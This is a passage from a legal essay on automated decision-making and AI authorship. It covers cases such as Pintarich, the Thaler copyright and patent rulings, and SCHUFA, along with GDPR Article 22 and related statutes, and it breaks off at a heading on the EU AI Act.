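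The majority thought such mix-ups were rare, but Kerr doubted it. In *iDecide*, a speech to immigration lawyers, the Australian judge Perry (2019) points out that the court heard no expert evidence on this and that agencies use these systems because they work on a very large scale.

In this case, the rule that a human mind must stand behind every official decision protected the tax office rather than the taxpayer. Pintarich still owed most of the interest and had to pay the office's legal costs. The judges did not let him argue that the letter was a binding contract, because he had not raised the point at the trial. Kerr added that the bank may have lost out as well, since it might never have made the loan without the letter, and nobody had asked for its view. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal. According to Huggins, a senator then asked the heads of the tax office how they would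 make sure taxpayers could rely on its letters.

The ruling could also harm people who want to challenge a computer's output. Huggins, in *Addressing Disconnection* (2021), explains that the main federal statute on judicial review allows courts to review "decisions". If a decision requires human input, more and more of what agencies do may escape review. The Constitution also lets people take officers of the Commonwealth to court, but judges have taken an officer to be a natural person. *Deliberation and automation* (2019), by Yee-Fui Ng and Maria O'Sullivan, therefore argues for a flexible, modern reading of the existing principles. The *Pintarich* majority does not rule out this reading, because it said that the cases on what courts can review were of little help in answering the question before it.

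### Statutes that name the decider

A legislature can avoid the dispute by specifying whose decision a computer's output is. Kerr mentions section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a program's decision as a government agency's. Similarly, section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 lets the minister arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to be used to make decisions that the minister may or must make, and treats those decisions as the minister's own. Lawyers call this a deeming provision, because courts must treat something as true whether or not it is. When a senator asked in 2012 what authority the government had for relying on a program called SkillSelect, the immigration department cited section 495A (Parliament of Australia, *Question Taken on Notice*, 2012). By 2017 a journalist had counted 29 provisions that authorise computers to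 decide for officials at 11 federal agencies.

Deeming settles who has to defend the result, but it does not imply that the minister thought about the application. The person who controls the program need not even be the person with the power to decide. A section in AustLII's *National Health Act 1953* lets the minister use programs for the minister's own decisions but puts them under the control of the department's secretary. Perry calls such constructions "highly artificial" and asks what happens when a program settles some elements of a decision and an official settles the rest. Artificiality alone is a weak objection, since the law also treats companies as persons. The more serious problem is that attributing a decision to a minister does not ensure that it was made carefully.

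Section 495B of Australia's migration law also lets the minister replace a program's decision if the program was not working correctly, but only with a decision more favourable to the applicant. If a similar rule had covered the tax office's template, Pintarich's bargain would probably have stood. In practice, the immigration authorities are more cautious than section 495A requires. They told The Koala News (*Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system*) that computers have helped to assess visa applications for over 20 years, including in decisions to grant visas, but that a human officer always makes the decision to refuse one.

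### Delegating a power and closing one's mind

Without a deeming provision, an official who wants to leave a decision to software is subject to two older rules. The first forbids anyone given a power by Parliament to delegate it without permission. British courts apply this loosely to ministers. In the *Carltona* case of 1943, a company objected that a civil servant had requisitioned its factory under a wartime power given to ministers. The Court of Appeal held that the decision of the civil servant, who had considered the matter, counted as the minister's, because no minister could personally attend to everything done in his name, and he answered to Parliament for what his officials did.

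Perry argues that this reasoning does not automatically extend to software. Permission to delegate to another person does not imply permission to "delegate" to a system, so she thinks the authority to do so should be stated expressly. She also wonders whether delegation is the right concept, since perhaps a program never acts independently of its programmers or the agency. This doubt seems justified for a program that adds up a pension, because using one is no more a delegation than using a calculator. It is less convincing for a language-model agent that reads an applicant's letter and assesses whether their circumstances are special.

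The other rule concerns discretion, which in law is an official's power to choose among several lawful outcomes. Officials may adopt a policy on how to use their discretion, but they must not "fetter" it by refusing to consider exceptions. In *British Oxygen*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970, a government department paid grants towards new equipment but never for items costing less than £25. The British Oxygen Company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The judges allowed the policy, as long as the department would always listen to anyone with something new to say. A program that only checks whether the price is below £25 applies the policy perfectly but cannot consider an argument for making an exception for the cylinders.

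An Australian parliamentary committee has made the same criticism of regulations that automate decisions about which visa holders may study sensitive technologies. HR Career's *Automated concern raised* quotes the committee's view that inflexible criteria may "operate as a fetter on discretionary power". The Law Commission of England and Wales raised a related difficulty in *AI and the Law*, a July 2025 discussion paper that makes no proposals for reform. When people challenge a public body's decision, judges check whether the body considered what was relevant and ignored what was not. Judges will find this hard to check if nobody can say what an automated system's output depended on.

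The rule against fettering is a greater obstacle for fixed programs than for language models, which can at least take in an argument their developers never expected. The rule against delegation would still apply to a model that weighed every such argument well, because that rule depends on what Parliament has authorised.

Legislatures can also make decisions easier to automate by removing discretion. Perry warns that the wish for efficiency may lead them to replace judgement with strict criteria too readily, sacrificing fairness to individuals. Australian law applies strict criteria to business names. The registry refused the name "Deco Australia" because it was nearly identical to "Aus Deco". The AAT, the tribunal that heard the appeal, upheld the refusal and commented that the Act's rigid provisions fitted the intention to create an automatic system. Little is at stake with a business name,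 but a rigid rule about disability support could do far more damage.

Strict criteria can also be unlawful. In its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government estimated what welfare recipients had earned in each period by averaging their annual income, and demanded money back on that basis. As Huggins explains, many of these people had irregular incomes, and averages could not prove that anyone owed anything. The legal defect was the reliance on averages rather than the lack of a human mind, because a clerk who averaged the same incomes by hand would have raised equally unlawful debts.

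### Computers that form "a state of mind"

Australia has yet to decide where automation should stop. On 20 July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to develop a federal framework for automated decisions by public bodies. iXBT's *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026) notes that this is a political commitment, not yet a law. The government still had to decide which systems the rules would cover, what explanations people would get, how they could appeal and who would enforce the rules. Even under the existing law, many agencies don't disclose whether they automate decisions. When the information commissioner's office checked 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

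An Australian government bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme would let computers make "evaluative determinations". iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the bill's explanatory memorandum defines these to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming "a state of mind". If a similar statute had covered tax interest, and a program had assessed Pintarich's request, the tax office could not have escaped the result by arguing that no officer had reached a conclusion. The former human rights commissioner Ed Santow objects that the bill would automate matters that ordinarily call for human judgement and make the results harder to review.

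Aged care has produced the opposite reaction. Since November 2025 an assessment tool has classified how much support older people can receive, using data that human assessors collect. The assessors could not override it, and it put some people in a lower category even though their health had got worse. The health department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill requiring such tools to support professional judgement instead of replacing it, though the lower house had not yet passed it when iTnews reported on it. A Senate committee has also called for immediate changes to the law to let healthcare professionals override the algorithms, according to Head Topics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*.

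In September 2026 the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would apply to federal agencies in general. According to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. New Zealand's government set a similar limit in May 2026, when parliament passed a bill that widened automation in the welfare system. In *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the government promises to use automation only where decisions are straightforward and "do not require discretion".

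### Germany, France and Italy

Germany has had a rule of this kind since 2017. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement in applying a vague term. An office could therefore automate a permit that the law grants to everyone over 65, but not one that it "may" grant where appropriate. Tax and social security have their own provisions, which allow full automation unless something about the case gives an official a reason to deal with it. These provisions are more flexible, but the system or the applicant has to alert someone to what is unusual about the case.

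The French Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes, was more concerned with control and explanation. In decision 2018-765 DC, it upheld a law that let public bodies base more individual decisions solely on an algorithm. It stressed that the body must define the rules and criteria in advance, tell people that it used an algorithm, explain the main features on request, and reconsider the case on appeal without relying on the algorithm alone. The body must also master the system and its changes well enough to explain in detail how the system handled a particular person's case. The Council concluded that a public body may not rely solely on a machine-learning algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.

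This does not rule out every trained model. If a scoring model's weights stay fixed after training, its rules do not change in use, and officials could approve each new version. They would still have to explain to an applicant how the model processed her application, which may be harder than approving versions if the model is a large neural network.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, changed its position on algorithms in discretionary decisions during 2019. Teachers had complained that software in a national hiring scheme had sent them to posts far from home without regard to their preferences. In April the court held that an algorithm is in effect a legal rule, which officials must be able to state in ordinary language and judges must be able to review. Officials must use their discretion when they design the software, which must then give a definite answer in every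 case. This resembles the town council that votes on how many points overcrowding should earn and leaves the addition to a clerk. In December, however, the court saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions. It required instead that people can find out how the algorithm works, that it does not discriminate, and that a person can check and overturn the result. The decision must also remain attributable to the body that has the power to make it.

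Of these three countries, only Germany has a general rule against letting a program make discretionary decisions. The rule is simple to apply, but it excludes a program even if the program would weigh the circumstances better than a hurried official. The Italian court's later approach avoids this problem but relies heavily on the person who checks the result.

### Directors of flesh and blood

Company law is stricter about who may hold office. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every member of a board of directors must be a natural person, the legal term for a human being. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires this of at least one director. In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm announced that it had given an algorithm called VITAL a seat on its board, but the program was never legally a director.

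British law allows one company to be a director of another as long as the board also has at least one human director, so the rule's purpose is not to ensure that every director has a mind. Parliament introduced the requirement because boards made up entirely of companies made it hard to find anyone to hold to account. A human director can go to prison or be disqualified, and creditors can find out who she is.

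British law also does not leave human directors free to obey a machine, because they have a duty to exercise independent judgement. If a bank's board let software set its lending policy and never examined the results, the policy would still be the board's, but the directors could be in breach of their duties. They could lawfully adopt the same policy after considering it. Whether a decision belongs to the board is therefore a separate legal question from whether the directors made it properly.

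### A mind or a mandate?

Most of these rules depend on who has the power rather than on a theory of what a decision is, since a legislature can change by statute whether a decision needs a human mind. Australia's Parliament has done this dozens of times, and German law allows a decision without one if there is a suitable provision and the matter involves no discretion. *Carltona* lets one person's thinking count as another's decision.

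*Pintarich* is the hardest case to reconcile with this account because the majority did ask what went on in someone's mind. But they asked only about people with authority to cancel the interest. If a cleaner at the Hobart office had weighed every argument in the file and concluded that Pintarich should pay no interest, there would still have been no decision. The mental process mattered because it showed whether an authorised person had used the power.

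The rules on discretion require more than a mandate. An official with a discretion must be willing to consider something new and let it affect the decision, which is close to exercising judgement. This requirement concerns how someone uses a power, and it does not imply that only a human could ever meet it. But a statute cannot meet it by deeming a program's output to count as the minister being "satisfied". The decision will be valid, but an applicant with an unusual case may no longer have anyone to persuade.

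## Why does the law recognise only humans as authors and inventors?

Australian law can treat a program's decision as a minister's, so a legislature could also treat a program's picture as the work of whoever runs the program. British law does something close to this. In the United States, a picture that a machine makes without creative help from a person has no author, and anyone may copy it. Under American and British patent law, a machine cannot be an inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler, who has spent years asking courts to recognise the output of his machines, brought the leading cases.

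### A picture without a human author

In May 2019 Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed the "Creativity Machine", an AI system he had built, as the author and himself only as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused because no human had made the picture, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal.

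The Copyright Act does not define "author". In the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the judges therefore inferred the meaning from what the rest of the Act takes for granted about authors:

- Ownership: a copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so the author must be able to own property.
- Lifespan: the copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
- Heirs: certain rights pass to a widow or widower, children or grandchildren.
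- Signature: an owner has to sign a document to transfer the copyright.
- Nationality and domicile: the Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, which suggests that authors have them.
- Intention: joint authors must intend to merge their contributions.
- Machines: wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools.

The judges did not regard any one of these features as necessary. Many authors have no children, and married women in the nineteenth century counted as authors even when the law stopped them from owning their copyrights. The judges argued instead that the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are human, since it refers to an author's widow, for example, and a machine cannot have one. History also supported this reading. The Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, and a commission set up by Congress to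 study the matter concluded in 1978 that a computer was an "inert instrument" that could do only what people directed it to do. Ada Lovelace had written much the same about the Analytical Engine.

The Act lets a company be the author of what its staff create, even though a company, like a machine, cannot have a widow. The judges replied that an employer is only "considered" the author under the Act, and so takes over a status that began with a human being. This is a reasonable reading of the text, but it also shows that Congress can give the legal status of author to something that did not create the work.

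### Questions the court did not decide

The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether a machine could be an "author" under the Constitution, which lets Congress protect authors' writings. It did not consider Thaler's argument that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, since he had not raised it with the Copyright Office. It also did not say how much of a work a person may leave to AI. The judges imagined machines that could respond to economic incentives, such as the android Data from *Star Trek*, and left it to Congress and the Copyright Office to deal with them if they arrive.

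The opinion comes closest to a claim about machine creativity in its remark that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything". The judges made this remark while discussing joint authorship and gave no evidence for it. They also said that intention is only one of several features that together point to a human author.

In May 2025 the full D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case after no judge asked for a vote. The Supreme Court declined to take it on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). Groups on both sides of the debate had asked the justices to clarify the law (IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, 2026). A refusal to hear a case does not endorse the lower court's ruling, so the Supreme Court has still not addressed AI authorship.

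### How much can a person leave to the machine?

The appeals court told Thaler that a person who "created, operated, or used" an AI system could be the author of a work made with it. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the case, concludes that requiring a human author will have little practical effect, because people can name themselves as authors. That would be true if typing a prompt were enough to make someone an author, but the US Copyright Office thinks it is not.

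The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the rule that copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of a portrait, although a camera had produced it, because he had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the light. A client who tells a sculptor what she wants is not an author, however detailed her instructions, if the sculptor decides how to carry them out. The Office thinks that someone who writes prompts is usually in the same position as the client.

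To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also specified the weather, lighting and framing. The resulting image showed a cat with a pipe but lacked the detailed woodwork the Office had requested. It also included a human hand holding the newspaper, which the prompt hadn't mentioned, and the prompt hadn't specified the cat's breed or pose. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

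In the Office's view, revising a prompt hundreds of times doesn't help a user claim authorship, because copyright does not reward effort and each attempt only "re-rolls" the dice. Critics point out that Jackson Pollock did not control exactly where his paint landed. The Office replies that authorship depends on how far a person controls the expression, not on whether the result is predictable, and that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and the movements of his own body. This answer is convincing for a single short prompt, but less so for someone who rejects hundreds of images because the light is wrong and rewords the prompt each time until it is right. The Office concedes that future tools might give users enough control through prompts alone to count as authors.

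Jason Allen's lawsuit tests whether a person can claim copyright in what an image generator produces from his prompts. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, made with Midjourney, won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He told the Copyright Office that he had entered at least 624 prompts, and he also edited the result. The Office refused to register the picture because he would not give up his claim to the parts Midjourney had generated, and he sued in September 2024. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Allen compares his use of Midjourney to using a camera, while the government says he is claiming expression that Midjourney created. Allen asked for judgment without a trial in August 2025, and the government did the same in January 2026. Law360's page on the case listed no ruling by June 2026.

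### An image made by prompting and edited by hand

Suppose an illustrator prompts a program for a picture of a lighthouse keeper reading by lamplight. She runs 40 versions and keeps the best. She paints a sleeping dog on the rug and repaints the keeper's face by hand, then selects the window and has the program redraw it with a storm outside. Finally, she combines the picture with 20 others and her own story to make a children's book. Applying the Office's principles gives these results:

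| Part | Protection |
|---|---|
| The wording of her prompt | Perhaps, as a piece of writing, but this gives her no right in the picture |
| The version she chose out of 40 | None |
| The dog and the repainted face | Yes, if they are original enough, which takes very little |
| The redrawn window | Uncertain: she chose where the change went, but the program drew the storm |
| The story | Yes |
| The choice and arrangement of pictures and text | Yes, for the book as a whole |

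A rival who copies the finished picture infringes the illustrator's copyright in the dog and the face, but may sell posters of the rest of the room with both painted over. To register the book, the illustrator must disclose any AI-generated parts that are more than trivial.

An artist can get more copyright protection for an AI-generated image by starting with a pencil sketch. The US Copyright Office registered *Rose Enigma*, an image the artist Kris Kashtanova made by giving a program a drawing of a masked face with roses. The registration covers the lines of the drawing that are still visible in the output, but not the realistic lips or the shadows that the program added.

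### Inventing in the mind

Thaler also tried to patent a food container with a fractal surface and a light that flashed to attract attention, both of which he said were invented by another of his systems, DABUS. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, had a clearer statute to interpret than the copyright judges did. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being, and the statement it requires from inventors uses "himself or herself", not "itself". The judges said they did not need to "ponder these metaphysical matters", meaning the nature of invention and any rights of AI systems. They left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help.

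The UK Supreme Court unanimously reached the same result in December 2023. British law defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, and the judges held that this must be a natural person. Thaler also argued that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS, much as a farmer owns the calves of her cows. The judges answered that this rule applies to physical things, not inventions. They added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

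American courts have long said that the decisive part of inventing is "conception", the formation in the inventor's mind of a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The idea must be a particular solution, not a goal or a research plan, and clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), the company's scientists had the idea of treating HIV with the drug AZT, and government scientists then tested the drug on the virus. The Federal Circuit held that the company's scientists were the only inventors for most of the patents, because the tests had confirmed an idea that was already complete.

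The US Patent Office applied this test to AI in guidance issued in November 2025. Under the previous guidance, from February 2024, the question was whether a person had made a "significant contribution" to an invention produced with AI. The Patent Office decided that this question, which comes from disputes between human co-inventors, does not fit AI because a machine cannot be a co-inventor. Under the new guidance, it treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases, and asks only whether a person conceived the invention.

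Calling the machine an instrument leaves some cases unsettled. If a chemist thinks of a compound and uses a model to predict whether it will block a certain enzyme, she has conceived the invention, and the model has done the job of the government scientists. If she asks for any compound that blocks the enzyme and the model gives her one, she had only a goal before she read the answer. A person who learns of an invention from a colleague does not become its inventor by understanding it, and it is unclear why learning of it from an instrument should be different. The Patent Office ordinarily presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors, so the question may arise only when a rival challenges the patent in court.

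### Other rules

In the European Union, a work must be its author's "own intellectual creation". The EU's Court of Justice said in 2011 that a portrait photographer meets this test by making free and creative choices about background, pose, lighting and angle, which leave a "personal touch" on the work. In 2012 it held that the labour of drawing up football fixture lists does not count if the rules of the task leave no room for such choices. The finished work must therefore reflect a person's choices. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, most EU governments agreed in 2024 that AI output could qualify only if the human input was significant.

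Chinese courts also require a human author, but some are readier to treat the user of an AI program as one. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court considered a picture that a man had made with the program Stable Diffusion. He had chosen more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result. The court held that the picture reflected his own intellectual achievement and that he was its author. Later rulings have gone both ways. In 2025 a court in Changshu protected an image of a heart-shaped balloon whose maker had revised his prompts and edited the result. A court in nearby Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because the designer could not show enough creative input of her own. The Beijing court and the US Copyright Office both require a human author, but they disagree about what people contribute when they write prompts.

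Under section 9(3) of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the legal author of a computer-generated work with no human author is the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation. Protection lasts 50 years. The section does not specify whether that person is the developer or the user of an image generator. In a 2006 case about a pool video game, a judge chose the programmer over the player. The section is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that a work be original. British courts have adopted the European test, which requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, and a work without a human author can hardly meet it. The government reviewed the section in 2021 and 2022 and left it unchanged for lack of evidence either way. It consulted again in December 2024, leaning towards repeal unless someone could show that the protection was beneficial.

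South Africa issued a patent naming DABUS as the inventor in 2021, though its patent office does not examine whether applications deserve one. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that only a person can be an inventor, but it let Thaler name himself and add that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention.

### Who needs the incentive?

One reason for requiring a human author is that copyright exists to encourage people to create, and machines need no encouragement. The D.C. Circuit made this point about the Creativity Machine. The point is true, but copyright in a machine's output would be an incentive for the people who build machines, run them and publish the results.

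Ryan Abbott, the law professor who represented Thaler, builds his case on those people. Moruzzi, in *Big Tech is wrong*, summarises his principle of "AI legal neutrality" as the view that the law should not discriminate between people and machines that perform the same creative or inventive activity. Applied to authors and inventors, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Copyrights and patents exist to give the public more works and inventions, and rewarding the maker is only a means to that end.
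2. The public benefits from a good drug or picture whoever or whatever made it.
3. Protecting machine output would encourage people to build creative machines and to disclose what those machines produce instead of keeping it secret.
4. So the law should protect the output, with the machine's owner holding the rights.

Although Abbott does not want machines to own anything, he would name the machine as author or inventor, mainly so that no person takes credit for work they did not do. Thaler's cases lend this some support. He lost after stating that a machine had done the work, whereas an applicant who keeps quiet about a machine may well get a patent.

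The Copyright Office accepts that Congress could create a new right for AI output but finds no need for one. Its report quotes the AI company Hugging Face, which said that hopes of copyright in the output drive very little innovation in generative AI. Developers already have patents, trade secrets and copyright in their software. An image that costs almost nothing to generate also does not need decades of protection to repay its maker. The Office fears that a large volume of cheap material would crowd out human authors, and that legal protection would make this worse. This concern is a good answer to the demand for neutrality, because a difference in scale can justify different rules for activities that are otherwise alike.

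These replies are weaker for patents. A model might find a promising molecule in an afternoon, but proving that it is a safe medicine can take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and few companies would pay for the trials if rivals could copy the drug at once. The testing needs the incentive, however, and a legislature could give an exclusive right to whoever pays for the trials without deciding that the model invented anything.

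### Owners and personalities

Another reason for requiring a human is that a right needs a holder, and a machine cannot own a copyright, sign a contract or sue. But the owner of a work is often not its creator, as when an employee draws something for a company, and a statute can name an owner even when there is no human creator, as section 9(3) does. The need for an owner therefore doesn't justify leaving the work unprotected.

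A third reason is that creativity is personal. Moruzzi argues that authorship requires agency, responsibility and expression, which she thinks today's AI lacks. She compares Pollock with a person who knocks over some pots of paint. The results might look alike, but only Pollock is an author, so causing a picture is not enough to make someone its author. Whether a machine does more than cause a picture depends on the disputes about agency and originality described earlier, which a legal rule cannot settle.

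The law also requires very little personal expression from people. In the United States a work needs only a slight creative spark, "no matter how crude, humble or obvious", and a tourist's photograph of her lunch will usually have it. The human requirement therefore makes more sense as a way of deciding whom the system is for than as a way of rewarding rich personal expression. A society may reasonably want to support people who write and paint, even if machines come to do both equally well.

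### Statutes written for people

The cases show that legislatures wrote these statutes for people, not that machines lack originality. American courts have also refused copyright claims based on the work of a monkey that photographed itself and of spirits said to have dictated a book, and those rulings are not evidence about the creativity of monkeys or spirits. The district judge in Thaler's copyright case did go further. AEI's *Another Courtroom Loss for AI Creations as Automatoners Prevail Again* quotes her as saying that a protectable work needs an originator "with the capacity for intellectual, creative, or artistic labor". A machine with that capacity would pass such a test, but the appeals court based its decision on the wording of the Act.

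The Copyright Office's position on prompts depends on machines contributing something. It denies that the person who asked for the cat is the author because the system was "largely responsible for determining the expressive elements in the output". If Gemini had added nothing to the prompt, the Office would have no reason to refuse her a copyright. This position is hard to reconcile with the claim that a machine only carries out its user's instructions. But the system's contribution does not make it original in the sense that deserves credit, since a roll of dice can also determine what a picture looks like.

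The judges in all three cases assumed, without testing it, that Thaler's machines had worked on their own, and asked whether the law allowed a machine to be an author or inventor. If a legislature ever allowed this, a court would have to examine what DABUS did and how much of it came from Thaler.

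## Which decisions does the law reserve for humans?

Thaler was free to run his machines as he liked, and lost only the right to name them as authors and inventors. A European bank that lets software refuse loans may be breaking the law even if every refusal is correct. Laws that restrict what people may leave to a machine mostly demand one of three things:

- A ban: nobody may use a machine for the task, even if a person approves the result.
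- A human at the final step: a machine may advise, but a person has to make the decision.
- A human on request: a machine may decide, but the person affected can ask somebody to reconsider.

### Article 22, step by step

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing" (GDPR.eu, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, the rule applies only if a decision is about an individual, rests solely on automated processing, and has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

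Suppose the bank's scoring model puts an online applicant's risk of default above the cut-off, and a program e-mails her a refusal. The refusal is a decision about her, and no person took part in it. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect, so all three conditions hold. If the same model only chose which advertisement she saw first, the effect would usually not be significant.

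A bank cannot avoid the rule by having a clerk click "confirm". Guidance from European data protection authorities, revised in 2018, requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the result.

The bank may still automate the refusal if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it and protects her rights, or if she has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the bank must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must provide the safeguards, which may include human intervention, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

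An applicant who missed payments while in hospital could therefore send the bank her discharge papers and insist that someone look at them. She has a right to this review, but the reviewer may still refuse her the loan.

Although Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right, the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, so a bank can violate it even if no customer complains. It therefore requires a human at the final step by default. When an exception applies, it usually requires one only if the person affected asks.

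### When a credit score is a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to make their payments and gives lenders the resulting score. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes how a consumer who was refused credit because of a SCHUFA score asked for information about the logic behind it and for data to be erased. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that scoring was not decision-making, because any harm came from the independent decision of whoever used the score.

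If SCHUFA had been right, the consumer would have had little chance of an explanation. The lender, which made the decision, did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no decision to explain. The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The court relied on the German court's description of lending practice, in which a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

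The court used "decision" in something like the thin sense, to protect people. If only decisions in the full sense counted, a decision based solely on automated processing would be a contradiction, and Article 22 would protect nobody. The court went slightly further than the thin sense, since a score selects nothing until someone applies a cut-off. It counted the score as a decision because the refusal followed from it almost automatically. The Australian taxpayer in *Pintarich* lost because no official had made up his mind, whereas a refusal falls under Article 22 because no human mind was involved.

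Under the ruling, whether SCHUFA has made a decision depends on what its customers do with its scores. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a poor score, and another reads their bank statements and refuses 60. SCHUFA has apparently made a decision about the first bank's applicants but perhaps not about the second's, although it sent both banks the same score. The judges did not set a percentage at which a score counts as a decision. According to the law firm Michalsons, they sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allows such scoring.

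In February 2025 the Court of Justice clarified what explanation people can expect of an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn, in terms an ordinary person could understand, which personal data the check had used and how, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

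### Britain reverses the default

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but has since replaced it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

Since 5 February 2026, a British bank has been able to refuse most loans by software without relying on one of the three exceptions. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. For ordinary data, Britain has largely replaced the requirement for a human to make the final decision with a right to request human intervention. Significant decisions that use sensitive data remain under tighter limits. In *Automated decision-making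 in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework built on safeguards.

### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in the same direction on 19 November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A bank that relies on the contract exception now has to show that the automated decision is necessary, which is difficult if its loan officers could handle the applications. Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* summarises the proposal as allowing the bank to use the exception even if the decision could be made another way. The amendment would have left the necessity condition with little effect, since it is odd to call a method necessary when another would do.

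The European Commission called its proposed amendments "targeted and technical" and did not prepare a full impact assessment. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that this amendment would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi is right about the contract exception, though the applicant would still have been able to ask for human intervention afterwards.

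The amendment has since lost support. It was missing from the first compromise draft that member states discussed, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council, which represents those states, approved its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Neither The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions Article 22 in its summary of that position.

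A June draft report by two European Parliament committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The full Parliament had not adopted a position when the Council approved its own, and the two cannot start negotiating until Parliament does. For now, Article 22 keeps its original wording.

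### Dismissal in California

California has moved the other way for people who already have a job. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate the decision using the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not act on an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

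Suppose software examines timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. If the reviewer finds that she was on protected leave, the employer cannot use the output to dismiss her, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*. An employer who relied primarily on the system must also tell the employee so in writing and, if she asks, describe the data it used about her.

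The California legislature avoided the question that divided SCHUFA and the consumer. Its definition of an automated system covers any tool that issues a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human discretion. The duties depend on how much the employer relies on the tool. But the statute does not define "primarily relies", so the courts will probably have much the same difficulty with it as with "draws strongly".

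Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, it would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. The new law does not protect outside job applicants. That omission fits the view that employers owe more consideration to their current employees, but hiring may be the decision applicants have the least chance to object to.

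Another of the September laws bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace the judgement of a licensed professional, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

### Oversight under the AI Act

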